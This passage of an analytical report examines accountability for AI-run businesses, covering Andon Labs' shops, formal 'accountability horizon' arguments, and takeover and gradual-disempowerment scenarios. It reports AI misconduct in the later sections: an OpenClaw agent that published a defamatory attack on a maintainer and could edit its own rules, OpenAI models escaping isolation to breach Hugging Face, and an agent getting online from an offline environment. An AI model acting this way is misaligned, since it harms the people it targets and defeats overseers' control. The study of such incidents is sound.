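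The customers were unusual too. Many visitors came to see the AI, which may have increased sales, and people at technology companies tried to trick the vending agents every day. Andon Labs acknowledged that this made the trials less realistic, but valued the free testing. An ordinary shop would face fewer attempts to trick its AI, but some of them might be attempts to steal.

The experiments also barely test the argument about scale. At a café with fewer than ten sales a day, a person could approve every sale in a few minutes. Andon Labs has shown that it can't read everything its agents write, but it hasn't shown that automated checks would keep a business that makes 100,000 decisions a day out of trouble. Its monitors often lacked the context to tell whether an agent's statement was true.

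Andon Labs has an interest in the results. Its main customers are AI developers who pay it to evaluate their models, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls the shop "Anthropic-backed". Barmann sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026). But Andon Labs also benefits from finding faults, because it sells safety testing, and it published many of the most embarrassing ones itself.

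The founders have been more cautious about the businesses than their slogan suggests. In August 2025 they wrote that their agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". They never expected the San Francisco shop to make a profit, and they describe the café as a controlled test, not a commercial venture. Petersson told *Fortune* that agents perform better in simpler businesses, and that cafés are harder because they involve baristas, contractors and city regulators. He estimated that AI could already run a vending machine company, and could run a retailer like Walmart in two years and a health care company in five.

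Petersson advises large companies to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business first and see where it fails. A bank, for example, could compare an agent's lending decisions with its officers' before giving the agent any money. But a shadow manager never has to deal with the consequences of its orders, so the test would miss some faults, such as Mona's egg order, which became a problem only when the eggs arrived.

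In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering its management software, Pion, to outsiders through a waiting list. Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* describes another startup, which promises a company run by an agent "with no human intervention" from a single prompt. At Andon Market, staff of an AI safety company reviewed the dismissal, guaranteed the wages and took responsibility for the lease. A customer who starts a business with one prompt may do none of these things.

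## The argument that accountability fails beyond a threshold of autonomy

Andon Labs could account for the dismissal at its San Francisco shop because its staff had reviewed the case first. The tests of a named person, real power and ability to pay all assume that a company can make a similar arrangement if it tries. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) challenge that assumption using a mathematical model of people and AI agents working together. They argue that above a certain level of autonomy, which they call the accountability horizon, no division of responsibility among the people and agents can satisfy four basic conditions.

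Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga try to calculate when that happens and how much responsibility remains unassigned. If they are right, a company above the horizon has to make its agents less autonomous or give up one of the conditions, because appointing better managers or keeping better records won't solve the problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga compare their result with the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system can meet all of a short list of fairness conditions, though they acknowledge that theirs depends on more assumptions.

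### Two kinds of autonomy

The model gives each AI agent four autonomy scores between 0 and 1, but the theorem uses only two. Executive autonomy is the share of an agent's actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's. The formula is 1 − I/H, where H is the total uncertainty about the agent's beliefs and I is how much of that uncertainty is removed by knowing the supervisor's beliefs. At 0, the supervisor's beliefs fully determine the agent's, and at 1 they reveal nothing about them. The two unused scores measure how far the agent's goals differ from the supervisor's and how much of its communication with others the agent starts.

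Suppose one of a bank's AI agents sets loan terms. It does what the supervising credit analyst would want in 10% of cases and follows its own policy in the other 90%, so its executive autonomy is 0.9. The analyst can anticipate only a fifth of what it does under its own policy, so its epistemic autonomy is 0.8. She can therefore predict the 10% of decisions that match what she would want and a fifth of the other 90%, or 28% in total. The remaining 72% is the product of the two scores, 0.9 × 0.8, which Tibebu and Shemtaga call compound autonomy.

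The definition of executive autonomy counts actions the supervisor would not approve, while this calculation counts actions the agent chose by its own policy. A good agent might choose everything by its own policy and still nearly always do what its supervisor would have approved. Its executive autonomy would be close to 0 under the definition and 1 under the calculation, so a company would have to decide which to measure.

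### A loop that joins people and agents

The theorem also requires a feedback loop that contains at least one person and at least one AI agent. Each member's output influences the next, and the last member's output influences the first.

At the bank, one agent might score applicants for risk and a second might set the terms. The analyst accepts or rejects the offers, and the scoring agent learns from her decisions. If she rejects several seaside hotels because their winter accounts are incomplete, the scoring agent learns to rate seasonal businesses as riskier, and the second agent raises their interest rates. The analyst now sees expensive loans to risky firms and rejects more of them. After a few months the bank has almost stopped lending to hotels, although nobody decided that it should.

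The theorem does not apply to a process without such a loop. In one of the paper's examples, 20 officials and staff in a government office review the output of four AI systems but give them no feedback in the same round of decisions. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that people can govern a process like this no matter how autonomous the AI is.

### The four axioms and the proof

Tibebu and Shemtaga treat responsibility for an outcome as a quantity divisible into shares, and they set four axioms for dividing it legitimately. Attributability means that only those who causally contributed to the outcome may bear a share. Under the foreseeability bound, a member's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome given what that member did and knew. If the analyst could foresee only a 28% chance that lending to hotels would collapse, she can bear at most 28% of the responsibility. Non-vacuity requires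 at least one member to bear more than some minimum share, so that a company can't spread responsibility until no one bears a meaningful amount. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1.

The proof that these can conflict is short:

1. By attributability, only members of the loop can bear any responsibility, because in the model nobody else affected the outcome.
2. Every member's foresight depends on predicting an AI agent, so nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − a, where a is the lowest compound autonomy among the loop's agents. By the foreseeability bound, nobody's share can exceed 1 − a either.
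3. If the loop has |C| members, their shares add up to at most |C| × (1 − a).
4. By completeness, the shares must add up to 1. This is possible only if |C| × (1 − a) is at least 1, so a can't exceed 1 − 1/|C|.

If a company has several loops of people and agents, the smallest one sets the threshold.

The bank's loop has three members, so its threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. If both agents have scores of 0.9 and 0.8, their compound autonomy of 0.72 is above the threshold. Each member can then bear at most 0.28 of the responsibility, so the three can bear at most 0.84 in total. The remaining 0.16 cannot be assigned, because adding it to the analyst's share would break the foreseeability bound and giving it to somebody outside the loop would break attributability.

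This contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity, but non-vacuity can lower the threshold. If the bank's regulator required some member to bear at least half the responsibility, no loop of any size could have a compound autonomy above 0.5.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also apply the formula to a hospital and a trading firm, using scores they chose for illustration. In the hospital, a diagnostic model, a treatment recommender and a physician form a loop whose lowest compound autonomy is 0.175, far below the threshold. The trading firm has ten traders and compliance officers and eight agents. Its smallest loop also has three members, but its lowest compound autonomy is 0.621, just below the threshold. If the agents became slightly more autonomous and this figure rose to 0.70, no one would bear a tenth of the responsibility, and at 0.94 that share would be 82%.

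### Who can bear the shares

The model lets AI agents as well as people hold shares of responsibility. If the trading firm's smallest loop contains one trader and two agents, the trader can bear at most 0.379 of the responsibility, so the agents together must bear at least 0.621. Tibebu and Shemtaga classify this firm as governable, although its agents can't pay compensation or lose their jobs.

One of the paper's lemmas limits the people's combined share of responsibility to n(1 − a), where n is the number of people and a is compound autonomy. This limit applies even below the threshold. When a loop contains only one person, any autonomy above zero leaves some responsibility that only a machine could bear. Two people can bear all the responsibility only while compound autonomy is 0.5 or less. If only people and companies can be accountable, the model therefore implies that accountability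 fails well below the threshold.

The proof also leaves out the people whom a court or regulator would be most likely to question. The bank's credit director chose to connect the two agents and to let one of them learn from the analyst. She has no share of accountability under the proof because she is outside the loop, on the grounds that nobody outside can affect what happens inside. But a director who sends the agents a new lending target every month does affect it. The model omits her decision to set up the system, which she would have to explain under the test of a named person.

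A bank is neither a human agent nor an artificial one, so the company itself can't receive a share. The theorem doesn't rule out Bovens's simplest option, which was to hold the organisation to account without looking for responsible individuals.

### Adding and removing members

The threshold rises with the size of the loop, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten, so a company could get below the threshold by adding people. If the bank put a second analyst into its loop, the threshold would rise to 0.75 and the four members could bear up to 4 × 0.28, or 1.12. The formula would then show no shortfall, even if the new analyst approved nearly everything at a glance. The problem of many hands suggests that adding people weakens accountability, because each extra participant makes it harder for outsiders to tell who should answer.

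The formula's figure of 0.28 is misleading here because it is only a ceiling. An analyst who pays no attention may foresee almost nothing, so her real limit may be close to zero. The same problem affects the paper's claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold. To prove it, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1. They take this from a legal theory in which the causes of a harm fully account for it, but knowing that three members caused an outcome doesn't show that any of them could foresee it. Three members who could each see a 20% chance of the outcome can bear only 0.6 between them, however low the agents' autonomy is.

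The theorem does not cover a business with no human decision-makers, which one might expect to be the clearest example of the problem. In the hospital example, the treatment recommender and an agent that allocates resources also adjust to each other in a loop without a physician, and the calculation leaves that loop out. Tibebu and Shemtaga count simulated systems with very high autonomy as governable if no loop in them joins people and agents. If the bank dismissed its analyst and let its agents learn only from each other, the theorem would no longer apply to it, even though no one would have become more accountable.

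### Foresight and probability

The most serious problem is that the foreseeability bound treats foresight as the probability of the outcome. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone on the way home, and does. Under the bound, the driver can bear no more than a thousandth of the responsibility. If the victim could foresee the accident no better, almost all the responsibility falls on no one, even though no AI is involved. In ordinary moral and legal thinking, the driver is fully responsible, because any reasonable person knows that drunk driving can kill. Likewise, the courier who fell on the unlit steps didn't have to show that her fall was probable.

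Common outcomes cause the reverse problem. In a recession, the bank might refuse 95% of hotels under almost any lending policy. The analyst can then confidently foresee a refusal while knowing nothing about the agents' reasoning, so her foresight is well above the 0.28 that the second step of the proof allows. Limited information about an agent restricts how much she can improve on her initial guess, but that guess may already be good. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes a term for how common the outcome is, but the theorem's bound omits it.

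These two cases show that the axioms can fail without any autonomy and hold despite a great deal of it. The likelihood of the outcome matters at least as much as the agents' autonomy, so 1 − 1/|C| is not a reliable threshold.

The law can also reject the bound outright, as it does wherever it imposes strict liability for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

### What the authors reply, and what they concede

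Tibebu and Shemtaga anticipate the objection that requiring completeness is too strict. If a society requires only a fraction γ of responsibility to be assigned, the threshold becomes 1 − γ/|C|. A regulator that accepted 80% would raise the bank's threshold to 0.733, and the bank's loop, at 0.72, would pass. They reply that a threshold remains for every value of γ, and that outsiders can't distinguish a share deliberately left unassigned from a failure to find out who was responsible. They concede that the choice of γ is a moral question, not a mathematical one.

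They also point out that courts can hold each of several defendants liable for all of an indivisible harm, so no part of it goes unassigned. That practice fits poorly with shares that add up to 1. If the bank and its software supplier each owe a hotel owner full compensation, their liabilities add up to 2, even though she can collect only once. Duties to explain don't divide into shares either. The analyst may have to explain what she rejected and the director what she connected, and a full answer from one doesn't reduce what the other must explain.

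Another suggestion is to let the members pool their knowledge. The paper argues that this raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. It accepts that the impossibility disappears if a society regards responsibility as belonging to the group, a view it finds in Ubuntu and Confucian ethics. The authors plan to develop a method of assigning responsibility to coalitions, which would keep the mathematics but drop the requirement for individual shares of responsibility.

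Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that better records and audits can't help while autonomy stays fixed. Their argument depends on how they classify the remedies. If the scoring and pricing agents explained themselves better, their epistemic autonomy might fall from 0.8 to 0.7. Compound autonomy would then be 0.63, below the bank's threshold. They count this as a reduction in autonomy, not an improvement in governance. A manager could reasonably call it both, since the agents would still make the same decisions.

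The paper acknowledges other limits. Its model covers only loops that settle into a stable state, so it excludes trading agents that drive each other's prices up without limit. It also assumes that who influences whom stays fixed. If measurement error could put each autonomy score off by 0.05, the product could be off by about 0.1, and the paper advises treating any system within that margin of the horizon as above it. The trading firm, at 0.621, would then count as above the horizon.

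Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random systems, each with five people and five agents. In every system, the unassigned share was zero below the threshold and positive above it. This result was guaranteed because the program calculated the unassigned share as 1 − |C| × (1 − a), which is positive exactly when a exceeds 1 − 1/|C|. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the simulations test only whether the model is internally consistent. The simulations don't show how many companies are near the threshold.

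Even without an exact threshold, many companies will face a choice. When people and agents keep adapting to each other, they will produce some results that none of them predicted. A company can then limit the agents, accept that nobody answers for some of those results, or hold somebody responsible who didn't foresee them. Under the third option, blaming the analyst would make her a moral crumple zone, which is very different from holding the bank responsible, since the bank built the loop and could change it.

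### *No One to Blame* and its twenty questions

Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a formula. They describe "constitutive AI unaccountability", in which the people, systems and institutions involved leave nobody who could serve as the accountable party. Other researchers have usually treated failures of accountability as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove.

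They searched a database, found 472 publications, and analysed 15 papers after screening and following up citations. They then reanalysed 27 interviews from an earlier project on AI accountability. Thirteen interviewees had a technical perspective, seven had a legal one, and seven worked on the social side of AI. From this material they drew up 20 conditions in nine categories, with a diagnostic question for each. One question is whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable for harmful outcomes, and another is whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene. These two questions closely match the tests of a named person and of real power.

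The researchers applied the questions to OpenClaw, the open-source agent system, using its documentation, a security study and a report of the incident in which one of its agents attacked a programmer. They detected 17 of the 20 conditions.

| Category | What it covers | Detected in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Many people, firms or agents contribute, or a powerful firm escapes the rules | 4 of 4 |
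| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue or punish the AI system | 3 of 3 |
| Regulatory gap | Rules are unclear, or the people who should follow them don't know them | 2 of 2 |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace it to its source | 2 of 2 |
| Moral incapacity | The AI system can't understand or learn from consequences | 1 of 1 |
| Temporal rationalization | The system acts too fast for oversight, or oversight decays over time | 2 of 2 |
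| Accountability displacement | People shift blame, defer to the machine, mistake it for a person, or hold a post without authority | 3 of 4 |
| Ideological rationalization | People present AI as inevitable or too complex to govern | 0 of 1 |
| Economic-driven prioritization | Profit or speed takes priority over accountability | 0 of 1 |

The conditions can make each other worse. Nguyen and colleagues found eight such links, each supported by at least three passages in the papers and interviews. For instance, commercial secrecy makes a system harder to understand, so people struggle to oversee it at the speed it works.

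The interviews also revealed a problem that none of the 15 papers discussed. Some people who build AI systems have no contact with the standards that are supposed to govern their work. A new rule about human oversight would do little at their companies until somebody told the engineers about it.

A score of 17 out of 20 is less extreme than it sounds, because the conditions are not equally important and some apply to every AI system. No current AI system is a legal person, a natural person or a being that can feel remorse, so even a carefully supervised lending agent would meet at least three. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one system, the most autonomous one publicly documented.

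The paper's supplementary material makes a much narrower claim of impossibility than the title suggests. It sorts the conditions by how far people could correct them. Only three are impossible to correct under any arrangement, and all three concern the AI system's inability to bear punishment or blame. A fourth, unclear regulation, falls in this class only where no applicable rule exists yet. Companies could use existing methods to correct the lack of a responsible person, or a responsible person's lack of authority. Most of the others would require changes that are possible but that some firms would resist, such as new liability rules or registration of agents.

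When the researchers write that accountability can be unachievable regardless of effort, they mean effort that leaves the existing arrangement in place. Tibebu and Shemtaga similarly hold autonomy fixed. Both papers give a company good reason to change how it uses agents, but neither shows that the company couldn't.

### The matplotlib incident

In February 2026 the OpenClaw agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The project required that a human understand any new code, and it had reserved this task for beginners.

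The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and personal information and published an attack on him, as he described in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). It accused him of prejudice and of fearing competition, and presented invented details as facts. The agent later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, mostly where someone had linked to its blog rather than his.

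Nguyen and colleagues noted that the agent was the only visible actor. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* page lists the agent itself, under that name, as the deployer in the incident. A court can't act against an operator nobody can find, so judging the incident fell to other programmers, and the agent's version of events persuaded some of them.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. According to The Shamblog's follow-up, *The Operator Came Forward*, the operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down.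 The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of these lines had been added.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. An activity log in The Shamblog's *Forensics and More Fallout* supports the first explanation. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. But the log covers only the agent's public activity, so it can't show what instructions the operator sent.

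The operator's story, if true, weakens the claim that nobody could have answered for the attack. A person had chosen the agent's task, let it publish without review, and kept it running for six days afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues counted speed among the conditions they detected, because the attack appeared before any oversight could intervene. But the operator could have required approval before each blog post was published. The failure was in tracing the agent to its operator, which Nguyen and colleagues themselves classify as a problem that registration and better logs could correct.

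The operator came forward only anonymously, which didn't restore accountability. The account explained a good deal, but nobody could verify it, and no court or employer could impose consequences on its author. The operator had also spread the work over AI models from several providers, so no single provider could see all of it. Shambaugh thinks the law needs to make operators liable and agents traceable to their owners, and that platforms should have to enforce those rules. A company that deploys agents under its own name already meets part of this demand, so the incident is better evidence about anonymous agents than about banks or shops.

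### Whether a gap does any harm

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps may occur but doubt that they are a serious problem. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), argues that those who worry about such gaps must show both when they arise and why they would be bad. If the bank compensates the hotel owners, corrects its agents and warns its staff, it isn't obvious how the lack of a blameworthy individual harms anyone. People already accept that no individual deserves blame for some accidents that careful companies cause.

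Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this position is unstable. Anyone who calls something a gap in responsibility admits that something which should be there is missing, and so can't consistently remain indifferent. This reply shows that the word "gap" implies a problem, but not how large the problem is. Königs could instead call the situation an accident without a culprit and keep the rest of his argument.

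Separating the kinds of responsibility that may be missing makes the disagreement easier to judge. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the gap is a set of four problems: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm in advance). Königs's optimism is more convincing about culpability than about the other three, since little may depend on finding a guilty person. If nobody at the bank can explain why it stopped lending to hotels, hotel owners can't tell whether to appeal, and if nobody has a duty to watch for such patterns, the next one will also go unnoticed.

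*Responsibility gaps and technology* gives a different reply, that the problem lies in people's ideas about responsibility and not in any advanced technology. The drunk driver case gives this some support, because a theory that can't hold the driver responsible is wrong even before it is applied to AI. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control. MJ Rathbun's operator had a good deal of control, but outsiders didn't know who the operator was. The bank's analyst has the opposite problem, since everybody knows her name but she controls very little.

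### Taking responsibility without being at fault

People can also fill a gap by accepting responsibility that they don't strictly deserve. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's summary, Daniel Tigard (*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, 2021) proposed a forward-looking kind of responsibility. On this approach, the useful question after the hotels lose their loans is who will correct the system, and somebody can take on that task without having foreseen the harm. Trystan Goetze proposed "moral entanglement", a form of vicarious responsibility, in which one party answers for what another did. A parent who wasn't careless may still owe a neighbour an apology for a window that their child broke. The people who build or deploy an agent could owe something similar for what it does.

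These proposals reject the foreseeability bound, but they avoid much of the unfairness the bound is meant to prevent. A credit director who agrees in advance to answer for the agents' unexpected behavior knows what she is accepting and can refuse the job or demand tighter limits. The remaining 0.16 in the bank's loop can then go to her because she has accepted it. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people can take on responsibility simply by saying so, much as a promise creates a duty.

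Claiming responsibility for an AI system is not enough if the speaker has no real choice or no power over the system. A manager could pressure a junior analyst into "taking responsibility" for agents she can't alter, and her declaration would only make it easier to blame her. The speaker must also be exposed to questions and consequences. MJ Rathbun's operator admitted to running the agent but hid their real identity, so Shambaugh got an explanation but had nobody to hold accountable.

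## The test of whether people can still stop and correct the company

A credit director can willingly take responsibility for a lending agent even if the bank can't lend without it. Suppose the bank dismissed its loan officers years ago, and she now discovers that the agent has almost stopped lending to hotels. She has the authority to switch it off, but then the bank couldn't lend to anyone. So she leaves it running and waits for the supplier to fix it.

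Under the test of correction, a company has enough human accountability if its owners, staff, courts or regulators could still notice that it was on a harmful course, stop it, and change what it does next. It fails if there is any one of these steps that none of those people or bodies can take. At the bank, the director noticed the problem and could stop the agent, but the bank fails at the last step because nobody there can judge a hotel's accounts without the agent. Only 6% of the organisations in the EY survey had the means to do roughly what this test requires.

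The test of real power concerns the person who answers for a decision, whereas under this test a correction can come from anyone, including a journalist or a judge. This test also requires more than accountability in Bovens's sense, because people must be able to stop the company and correct what it does. In Bovens's sense, a court that can question a company's executives and fine them holds them to account even if the company carries on as before.

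### Why supporters look past single decisions

This test comes mainly from researchers who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. They reason that people can repair most bad decisions, as when a bank reopens a loan application or an insurer pays for a broken wrist. These repairs depend on courts that companies obey and owners who know what their companies are doing. If people lost that control over companies, the other tests would stop working too. Liability is no help against a disaster that ruins everyone, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Supporters therefore consider permanently losing the ability to correct mistakes far worse than making many mistakes.

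They also point out that a series of decisions can be harmful even when each one is acceptable. Suppose an AI-run bottling company buys wells in a dry valley, each at a fair price and with a permit. An auditor who checked any one purchase would approve it, but together the wells will drain the valley's groundwater. Somebody has to look at the whole pattern and have the power to change it.

### The production web

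*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes the best-known scenario of this kind. Software firms start to sell an assistant that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, even settling disputes among staff, and it soon replaces managers in nearly every industry. Companies that automate less fall behind because automated ones make deals faster. The automated companies trade more and more with one another in materials, construction, electricity and goods made by robots. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it, and their remaining workers retire on generous terms.

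These companies pursue a mixture of profit, size and market share that their software learned from human executives. People benefit at first, but they gradually lose the ability to tell whether the companies are acting in their interest. By the time people are certain that the companies aren't, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

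Critch attributes this outcome to a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that would lead to much the same result whichever companies took part. Here the process is competitive pressure to produce, so no single person or machine causes the outcome. If one company cut its output to protect the water supply, others would take its customers. Each company could have shareholders and enough money to pay ordinary claims, so none of them has to be a wolf, the dangerous agent without an owner.

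Critics ask why an AI system that served its shareholders well would take part in this. A well-designed firm could automate fully, trade with the others, match their efficiency and still use its resources as its owners wished, and its owners need air and water. This objection is good where a company would harm mainly its own shareholders, but weaker for damage that everyone shares, such as pollution, because a company that stops alone gives up its profit and prevents only a small part of the harm. Governments normally deal with such cases by restricting all companies at once, so humanity dies out in Critch's story only if both markets and governments fail.

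### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why governments might fail. It argues that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Votes and laws matter too, but people can defend their rights more easily when they can withhold their work. As AI systems replace people in these roles, human influence could decline even if no law changes and no AI system is hostile.

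Employees can refuse an order, resign or tell the authorities. Howard Wilkinson, a manager at Danske Bank's Estonian branch, warned his superiors about suspicious customers in 2013. The bank took about two years to close the business he had warned about, so a whistleblower doesn't guarantee a correction, but without one, outsiders may never learn about the problem. A developer could train an AI agent to refuse unlawful orders or even report them, but a company that disliked this could switch to a more obedient model.

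Competition then puts companies that keep their staff at a disadvantage. Suppose a bank has £1 billion in business loans and employs 200 loan officers at £60,000 each, or £12 million a year. A rival that replaced its loan officers with cheap software could charge 1.2 percentage points less interest. If the first bank's customers leave, it has to make the same cuts or shrink. Each step can be lawful, since companies may buy software, make staff redundant and lower their prices, so a regulator looking for a broken rule might never find one.

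Kulveit and colleagues also expect people's loss of influence in one area to cause losses in others. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI-run companies instead of wages has a reason to please those companies, which can also spend money on lobbying and persuading the public. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that incremental progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe, and that preventing that catastrophe would take new research, regulation and international coordination.

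The argument is more convincing about incentives than about the final outcome. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies pay them pensions and politicians compete for their votes, so people can stop being economically useful without losing their influence. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people share a society with workers and soldiers who expect to retire one day, and that AI systems would have no such expectation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That progress depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, and a society with failing institutions might be unable to sustain it.

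### Whether owners and governments could still intervene

Owners and governments keep their legal powers however few people a company employs. Shareholders can replace the directors, a regulator can withdraw a licence, and a court can order a company to close. Andon Labs could shut its San Francisco shop at any time without Luna's agreement. Automation might even strengthen an owner's control, because software that follows instructions doesn't resist a reorganisation as employees might.

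The legal power to stop a company is less useful when stopping it would hurt everyone who relies on it. In 2008 governments could have let failing banks close, but they rescued many because households and businesses needed them for payments and credit. Regulators in America and Europe later required large banks to plan for an orderly closure. They could also require an AI-run company that provides an essential service to plan how it would keep the service running with its agents switched off, and to rehearse the plan. The rehearsal would show whether enough people still knew how to do the work. Rehearsing would also cost money, so regulators would have to require it of competitors too.

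AI may also improve oversight. A monitoring system can read every transaction, while auditors can read only a sample, and a regulator with its own AI could look for patterns across thousands of companies. This mainly helps people notice problems, and they still have to decide what to do about them. The monitor can also be wrong. OpenAI uses AI to check its models' written reasoning, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that this reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

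### How much AI laboratories delegate

AI laboratories are a good place to look for early evidence because they have delegated more work to AI than most companies, including the work of building the next AI systems. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote 80% of its code and that human review had become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September the share was over 90%, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

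According to the same filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If reviewing an engineer's daily output took half an hour in 2024, reviewing it as carefully would now take more than 22 hours. Anthropic's engineers must therefore be reviewing code less closely, relying on automated checks, or both.

Writing code to someone else's plan is different from choosing what to investigate. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so errors in their judgement could also distort the measure of how much they decide.

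By April 2026, AI was generating 75% of Google's new code, which human developers then reviewed, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Boonstra (2026), a Google Cloud engineer, found that the bottleneck had moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*).

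DeepMind's 88% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things. DeepMind counted changes in which a person took some part, while Anthropic estimated how much work Claude led, and an engineer could contribute to a change that an AI system had led. DeepMind's figure is more relevant to the test of correction, because people who still steer the work have a chance to notice a fault and redirect it. But neither figure shows whether the company's staff could repair the code if they had to switch the models off.

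Anthropic has warned that people could lose control of AI systems at a later stage, when the systems might fully build their successors. Rare faults could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company wants the world to have a verifiable way to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI.

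### The July breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show how correction works at a leading laboratory. In July the company reduced the safeguards on two of its models to test their full hacking ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

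The public first heard about the breach from its victim, Hugging Face, which reported it the week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Other companies can't count on detecting an attack as Hugging Face did, so relying on victims is a poor way to learn of a laboratory's mistakes.

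OpenAI published an account of the incident and described what it had learned. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said there was "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. The FBI declined to comment, and others called for more transparency, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). The public therefore had an explanation within days, but it was mostly what OpenAI had chosen to disclose.

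In August OpenAI paused part of its most advanced training and moved resources into safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the July breach and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were strong enough for it to continue, citing a 186-page risk report. The Next Web reports that OpenAI put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at 20%.

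The episode partly supports both sides of the argument about competition. OpenAI slowed down although its closest rival did not, so competition doesn't always prevent caution. But a company that spends a fifth more on computing for safety has a reason to stop doing so if its rivals don't follow, and two weeks is a short time to bear that disadvantage.

### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent reached the public internet from a training environment that was supposed to keep it offline. A monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got online, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

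OpenAI therefore noticed the problem quickly but was slow to halt it. It then made a much larger correction: it paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until 1 October, and decided never to resume training the model involved. A leading laboratory can evidently still stop its most important work for at least eleven days. This is evidence against the view that people can no longer stop or correct AI companies, although a year-long pause would be a much harder test.

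The company makes such decisions itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. This gives OpenAI a clear chain of accountability, but a leader who rejects a recommendation answers first to colleagues and directors.

OpenAI published its incident report five days after the agent got online. The report let outsiders ask why the automatic stop had failed. California and the European Union also regulate the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under both sets of rules, applies to some internal uses in which a model might get around human oversight. The laws therefore cover some incidents that happen before a model has any customers.

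### A halt within thirty-five seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a training run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

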